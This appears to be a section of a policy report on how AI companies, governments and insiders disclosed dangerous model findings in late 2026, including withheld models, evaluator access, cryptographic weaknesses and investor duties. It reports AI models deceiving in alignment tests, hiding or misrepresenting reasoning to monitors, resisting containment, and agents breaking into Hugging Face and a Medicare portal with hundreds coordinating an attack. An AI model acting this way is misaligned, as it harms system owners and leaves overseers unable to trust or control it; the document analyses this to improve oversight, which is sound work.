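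The approval of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner shows how delegated safety checks can fail. The US aviation regulator let authorised Boeing employees approve much of the design on its behalf. After two crashes killed 346 people, a House of Representatives committee found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the regulator about the flight-control software involved. Some of the authorised employees had known that a test pilot in a simulator reacted too slowly to the software, with results the pilot called catastrophic, and had not reported it. AI companies have more freedom than Boeing had, because they write their own thresholds. Boeing's regulator wrote the safety standards, had to certify the aircraft before it could carry passengers, and could ground it afterwards. But one case can't show how often delegation fails, and many aircraft approved in a similar way have flown safely.

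### The companies' case for judging their own models

AI companies have good reasons to make the first judgment themselves. They can test a model during training, when no outsider has it, and their engineers know best how to bring out its abilities. An outside team that started only after training might have taken longer than the 25 days OpenAI needed for Astra, while the model stayed in use inside the company or defenders waited for a warning.

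Every outsider with access is also another target for thieves. In May 2026, attackers tried and failed to reach METR's internal data through a connection that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR (2026) treated this and the earlier theft of an access key as near misses and spent more on security. An evaluator that holds several companies' secrets would be a more valuable target than METR was then.

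Outside tests can themselves cause harm. The UK institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, as it normally did at the time, but has since stopped this practice. All four incidents that Anthropic disclosed happened in tests built by one outside partner, where a misconfiguration connected the models to the internet.

These are reasons to choose evaluators carefully and secure their systems, but they don't show that companies should work alone. OpenAI's test led to the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic left the Mythos announcement in a public data store. Outsiders also don't have to wait until training ends, because embedded evaluators can watch the tests as they happen. A small team working on the company's own computers also creates fewer copies of its secrets than a separate laboratory would.

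Companies can also point out that METR has so far agreed with Anthropic's overall verdict of low or very low risk. That is evidence for Anthropic's judgment, but not for the judgment of companies that have never shown an outsider their internal assessments. It is also limited to models that METR considered safe mostly because they weren't capable enough to be very dangerous.

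## September to December 2026: Withheld models, staff warnings and cryptographic findings

Outside evaluators can judge only what a company shows them. In the second half of 2026, people outside the companies also learned about dangerous models from newspapers, employees, accidents and an intelligence agency. The table uses the five content levels, which run from saying only that a concern exists (1) to giving enough detail for replication (5).

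| Subject | When outsiders learned | Trigger | Recipient | Content level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents | By 25 July | A break-in that month | Public | An account of the incident |
| Critical cyber rating for Astra | 7 August (suspected), 1 September (confirmed) | Test results | Public | 2, then 3 and part of 4 |
| Breach of an Australian Medicare portal | September | A break-in in June | Australian government | An account of the incident |
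| GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | A newspaper report | Public | Part of 2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | Limited release | Selected defenders and the public | Part of 2, with an example |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | 22 November | OpenAI's own choice | Public | Scores, but no danger or threshold |
| Unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic | 24 November | Insiders talking to a reporter | Public | 1 |
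| Anthropic's training delay | 30 November | A decision to postpone training | Public | 1 |
| Weaknesses in cryptography | By October (US government), 2 December (public) | Research findings | US government, then the public | Confidential details for officials, part of 2 for the public |

### What the companies announced

On 30 September, Google said it would withhold Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public for now, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that the first users were vetted cyber defenders in the Fairwind Program, who received the model without its usual limits on cyber tasks. Google also said that Argon had found a critical flaw in software used by hospitals worldwide.

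Google's announcement went further than its safety framework, which doesn't require it to tell the public about a dangerous model, but it was also a product launch. Kanchwala (2026), in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*, reported that wider access would begin with paying developers and subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan, but that Google had confirmed no date for a general launch. Without a date, a hospital's IT department couldn't tell whether it had two weeks to prepare or six months. Google could have promised a minimum period before the general launch without setting a date. It published a post about the model's safety, Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, on 13 October, nearly two weeks after the defenders got access.

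OpenAI had given clearer notice of Astra, which it released as GPT-6 Astra, but independent support for the Critical rating came much later. On 1 December, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both models had taken over its hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, did so at a median cost of $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had never succeeded.

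Unlike the network the institute had used to test Claude Mythos Preview in April, this one was hardened, and the institute had not planted a way in. But nobody was defending it, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. The institute had also switched off the models' safeguards, so the result shows little about what an ordinary customer could do. The institute still concluded that the result supported the Critical rating. By then, customers had been using GPT-6 Astra for 89 days. The institute may have told officials sooner, but for most of the autumn a company deciding whether to speed up its repairs had to rely on OpenAI's own claims.

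On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, so the model did not exist yet. Amodei wanted the time for work on security and alignment, and said that no incident had prompted the decision.

The essay also covered models that already existed. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its filters against misuse were not good enough for them. It had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. These statements are closer to danger warnings than the training delay is, but they are hard to use because neither identifies the model, the date or the test result behind the decision. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for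 latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes both passages, but also describes the six-week training delay as a delay to a model's release. If a specialist reporter can confuse these decisions, a hospital manager is unlikely to work out which model is worrying and whether anybody is using it.

One of Amodei's smaller changes may be more useful for disclosure. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. During those two weeks, before the model begins to influence its successors, Anthropic could tell a regulator or an evaluator what its tests had found. That would partly answer Greenblatt's objection that nobody can say when internal deployment starts.

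### What newspapers and employees revealed

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company had shelved it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* relayed the newspaper's more specific account that the model had been more deceptive and had struggled to keep to the tasks it was authorised to do. The newspaper is the only public source for those details.

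OpenAI's decision to cancel a planned launch after a bad test is encouraging. But because the model was never released, OpenAI didn't have to publish a release report on it. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was on sale within two months. Customers would have had good reason to ask how OpenAI had corrected the deception and whether it had tested the new model in the same way. A short public note naming the test the shelved model failed and giving its score would have let them compare the two models.

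Outsiders may know nothing about other withheld models. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the Trump administration had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and that the National Security Agency examined such models more thoroughly than the public knew. The article doesn't identify the models, their makers or the reasons. If it is right, the early access arranged under Executive Order 14409 has led to decisions that outsiders can't review.

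The broadest warning came on 24 November from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. They told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release such models safely. They said the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

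Neither company denied this in the replies that Mills reports. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold models back even when this was costly. In answering the reporter's questions, the spokesperson also mentioned a delay to pretraining, apparently the one that Amodei announced six days later.

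Employees can warn the public before their company has reached a conclusion, and can say things its lawyers would remove. They can also reveal disagreement within the company, whereas a system card gives one conclusion even if half the safety team disagreed with it. The sources took a risk by speaking to journalists, which California's whistleblower protection doesn't cover.

The number of sources doesn't show how common their view is. If two companies employ 10,000 people between them, a reporter could find two dozen worried employees whether 50 or 5,000 were worried. Alarmed employees also have more reason to call a reporter than others do. Readers can't tell how many of the sources had seen a model hide its reasoning and how many had heard about it from a colleague. The sources didn't give a score, a date or a threshold, so nobody can later check whether they were right.

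Their account bears on METR's October review, in which METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. The review described the situation in July. If newer models are much more capable and can deceive their monitors, that reason may no longer hold. Anonymous sources can't establish this, but METR's staff inside Anthropic could investigate it. An unsigned warning is probably most valuable to people like them, who already have access and need to know where to look.

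Some of Mills' sources proposed keeping the most advanced models permanently inside the companies and selling only products built using them. This would reduce misuse by customers but not the dangers inside the companies. Laws that require a public report only when a model is released would also never apply to the most dangerous models.

### How late notice of an accident can be

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and Nathan Calvin of Encode was discussing the attack with Fortune by 25 July, so the public learned of it within a little over three weeks. METR's independent investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had communicated, and that roughly 700 had joined the attack. Quick notice let outsiders examine the evidence while it was fresh and question OpenAI before it released its next model.

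The Australian government waited much longer to be informed, between nine and seventeen weeks depending on the exact dates. An OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, in June, and the government heard about it only in September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

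No public evidence shows that the delay caused further harm to patients. But for most of the winter, it kept officials from searching their own records for signs of what the agent had done and from judging for themselves whether anybody needed a warning. They could not conclude that the effects were minor until months after the event.

The delay may also have harmed people outside Australia. The Medicare breach came before the attack on Hugging Face. Fortune reported that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. If OpenAI knew about these cases as they happened, it could have warned other companies before July that its agents were entering systems without permission. Hugging Face might then have watched for the agents, though it is impossible to say whether that would have stopped the attack.

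Anthropic did not find one of its own models' January break-ins until August. If a legal deadline starts only when a company discovers an incident, notice may still come seven months late unless the law also requires the company to monitor its agents and search its records.

The existing deadlines might not have helped Australia. California's law covers few incidents in which nobody is hurt, and the reports go to an office in California. This case would have fallen under a simple rule that required any company whose model enters somebody else's system to tell the owner within a few days of finding out. Software researchers already accept a similar duty to report a flaw first to the people who can fix it.

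### A discovery that the companies would not describe

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had to deal with unreleased models that had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps internet traffic private.

When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers agree on a secret key using a method that relies on a mathematical problem nobody knows how to solve quickly. A weakness in the method is a faster way to solve that problem. No single vendor can fix it with a patch, so everyone who uses the method has to replace it, including owners of equipment that has the old method built in for its whole working life.

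Since 2024, the US standards agency NIST has issued "post-quantum" standards to replace the older methods. They rest on different mathematics and should withstand future quantum computers. A warning about the companies' findings could therefore be useful even without technical detail, because anyone who hears that the older methods are weaker than expected can start moving to the new ones.

The timing still matters, because spies can store encrypted data now and read it later. The NSA warned that adversaries were already doing this, as Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, reported. The cryptographer Michele Mosca's rule of thumb shows what a delay costs. Let *x* be the number of years that data must stay secret, *y* the years needed to replace the old encryption, and *z* the years until somebody can break it. Data is exposed if

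*x* + *y* > *z*.

Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 20 years, the hospital needs four years to replace its encryption, and an attacker will be able to break the old encryption in 15 years. The last records sent under the old encryption must stay secret until year 24, nine years after the attacker becomes able to break it. An early warning can't protect records that an attacker has already copied, but each year sooner that the hospital finishes the replacement protects a year's worth of new records.

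The US government heard before the public did. VandeHei reports that in private talks under way since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing office that they were progressing much faster than expected. They had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report, cites a source who said Anthropic had paused such research by October. The NSA had requested the pause, so officials knew about the research at least 32 days before they warned the public on 2 December.

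### A week of confusing warnings

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that unreleased Claude models had found a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Independent cryptographers judged that it would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical. Anthropic said it had become somewhat less confident in the long-term security of the two standards.

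On Wednesday, the NSA urged the operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. It cited private disclosures by AI companies but did not name the companies or the affected methods. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Apple and Microsoft, supported the call. The same day, the NSA and two other federal offices said the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

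There were two discoveries, one about the new encryption standards and one about older methods still in use. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) presented the NSA's advice as following from Anthropic's Monday announcement, so an attentive reader could easily have concluded that AI had damaged the new standards and that the government's answer was to adopt them faster. Rumours that AI was close to settling P versus NP, an open question in computer science with consequences for encryption, added to the alarm. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that bitcoin fell sharply, cybersecurity shares soared, and even experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was.

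On Saturday 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI to clear this up. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses did not affect the post-quantum standards, were unrelated to Monday's announcement, and posed no immediate threat to the public. Both companies said they would move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, years sooner than planned. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries.

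The Wednesday warning could have included almost everything that made the Saturday statement clearer, with little risk, because telling people which standards are unaffected barely helps an attacker. The companies and the government had consulted closely on what to disclose, but they seem to have thought more about what attackers might learn than about how other readers might misunderstand the warning.

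They had a better case for leaving out the names of the weak methods. Naming them would show rival code-breakers where to concentrate, which Bostrom calls an attention hazard. It would also help a hospital with two engineers decide which system to replace first. But the NSA advised listing every public-key method in use and preparing to replace the vulnerable ones, and engineers can begin that work without the names.

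Outsiders can't check the discovery. The best support for it comes from Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) relays his comment to the Financial Times that the discovery was new and valid. The companies could have added a hash commitment to each confidential report, as Anthropic did for the flaws that Mythos Preview found. People could later have confirmed when the reports existed and whether the government had waited too long to warn them.

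### Whether to slow the research

According to Reuters' sources, the NSA asked for a pause in AI-powered cryptography research as well as secrecy. They said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all complied, and that Google's work had almost stopped in November. VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied, and the joint statement did not mention a pause. The agency was also considering rules that would require security clearances for such sensitive work, limit what commercial users could do with AI models in cryptography, and give the NSA a first look at any significant code-breaking result. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. If they became law, they would be the strictest American limits on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried to control strong encryption and failed.

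Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for work on cryptography, argued against slowing down in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). She supported careful disclosure but said no one can assume that such discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. Cryptographers trust a method because many people have tried to break it and failed. If honest researchers stop trying, they lose their warning of what dishonest ones may find. Goldwasser also co-founded a company that sells data-protection technology, though her argument doesn't depend on that.

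The facts partly support her. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, and a third was making progress in the same area. It would be surprising if nobody else could do the same. Anthropic's other finding also supports her, because it concerned the replacements. Engineers who are about to rebuild the world's security on new mathematics need to know about any weakness in it before they finish.

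Supporters of a pause can answer that American companies have the most advanced models, so researchers in other countries may need longer to repeat the work. VandeHei reports that one fear among intelligence officials is that China could steal the work. A pause would leave less to steal while defenders replace their old systems. This argument is stronger for a pause of a few months than for one of a few years, and it depends on defenders using the time. It also mainly supports pausing work that turns a weakness into a working attack. Researchers could pause that work and still look for weaknesses, especially in the new standards.

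OpenAI's position is not entirely clear. The joint statement cited Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries. The next day, Sam Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how companies do such sensitive work and "who sees what when".

Giving the NSA a first look at such findings would let an agency that breaks codes decide whether to warn the public. In this case it did issue a warning, sooner than the companies had expected, which is some evidence that it doesn't automatically keep such discoveries for its own use. But outsiders would need to know what it had chosen not to announce before they could trust it with every future finding.

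### What OpenAI's training record told competitors

On 22 November, OpenAI published a record of its models' pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. It is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each fragment of text that came next. A model that always gave the right fragment a probability of 1/4 would have a loss of about 1.39. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. In this example it is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely fragments.

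METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. This was unexpected, because the usual scaling laws predict diminishing returns. In a simple version, loss is proportional to *C*⁻ᵇ, where *C* is the computing power used in training. If *b* is 0.05, ten times as much computing power reduces the loss by about 11%, and the next 11% takes ten times as much again. A much faster fall suggests that OpenAI had both improved its methods and used bigger computers.

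The record contained no warning about a particular danger. A lower loss is good evidence of how fast AI is advancing, and governments could use it to judge how soon their plans will be out of date, but it doesn't show whether a model can break into a power station or deceive its monitors. OpenAI suggested that AI might bring a rush of further advances in pretraining as early as 2027. The post also contained a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development, and Altman called the post the most important thing the company had published in some time, according to Mills.

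Competitors learned that large improvements were still available and roughly when OpenAI had begun to make them, but not the methods. OpenAI had measured the loss on its own private code, so a competitor can't run its models on the same text to see exactly how far behind it is. It can only compare how quickly the two companies are improving. In the race models, a team cuts its precautions when it sees that a rival is just ahead, but this record shows a rival's position much less precisely than those models assume.

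Nobody has shown that a rival sped up in response. Anthropic instead announced its training delay eight days later, but its spokesperson had already mentioned a delay to Mills, and Amodei didn't present it as an answer to OpenAI. Amodei hoped that Anthropic's example would encourage other companies to support a wider halt, but by early December none was known to have postponed its own training because of it. The delay also gave competitors little advantage. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

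Two weeks is too short to judge the effect of OpenAI's record. A company that read it on 22 November and moved more computing power into pretraining might not have results for months, and would have little reason to explain why it made the change.

### What Anthropic now owes its investors

Anthropic went public in November, and its executives marked the listing at the Nasdaq on the 19th (photograph in Ben-Sasson, 2026, *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*). The listing created new duties to disclose, but they protect people who buy shares. Under US law, information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. A model's threat to hospitals is material if it could lead to lawsuits, a ban or lost sales, but may not be if the company expects none of these.

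A prospectus must not contain a material falsehood or leave out a fact if the omission makes the rest misleading. This may be why Anthropic disclosed in its amended prospectus that it had met its threshold for automated research.

Once a company is listed, fraud rules punish half-truths more readily than silence. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* in 2024, the US Supreme Court held that investors could not sue under the main anti-fraud rule over an omitted fact unless the omission made something the company had said misleading. Nasdaq's rules are stricter on paper. They require a listed company to announce material information promptly except in unusual circumstances, but the exchange enforces them itself and the exception leaves room for secrecy. A separate federal rule, adopted in 2023, gives a listed company four business days to report a cyberattack on its own systems once it decides the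 attack is material. The theft of a valuable model's weights could well qualify, though the attorney general can delay the report on national security grounds.

None of these rules requires Anthropic to announce a test result simply because it is dangerous. They could even discourage candor, since a worrying statement may lower the share price and lead recent buyers to sue. In the case of the cryptographic findings, according to Reuters' source, Anthropic had stopped a line of research at the NSA's request before it sold its shares, and the public heard about the findings only afterwards. A court would ask whether a reasonable investor would have cared about a pause in one area of research, rather than whether the owners of vulnerable systems had needed to know.
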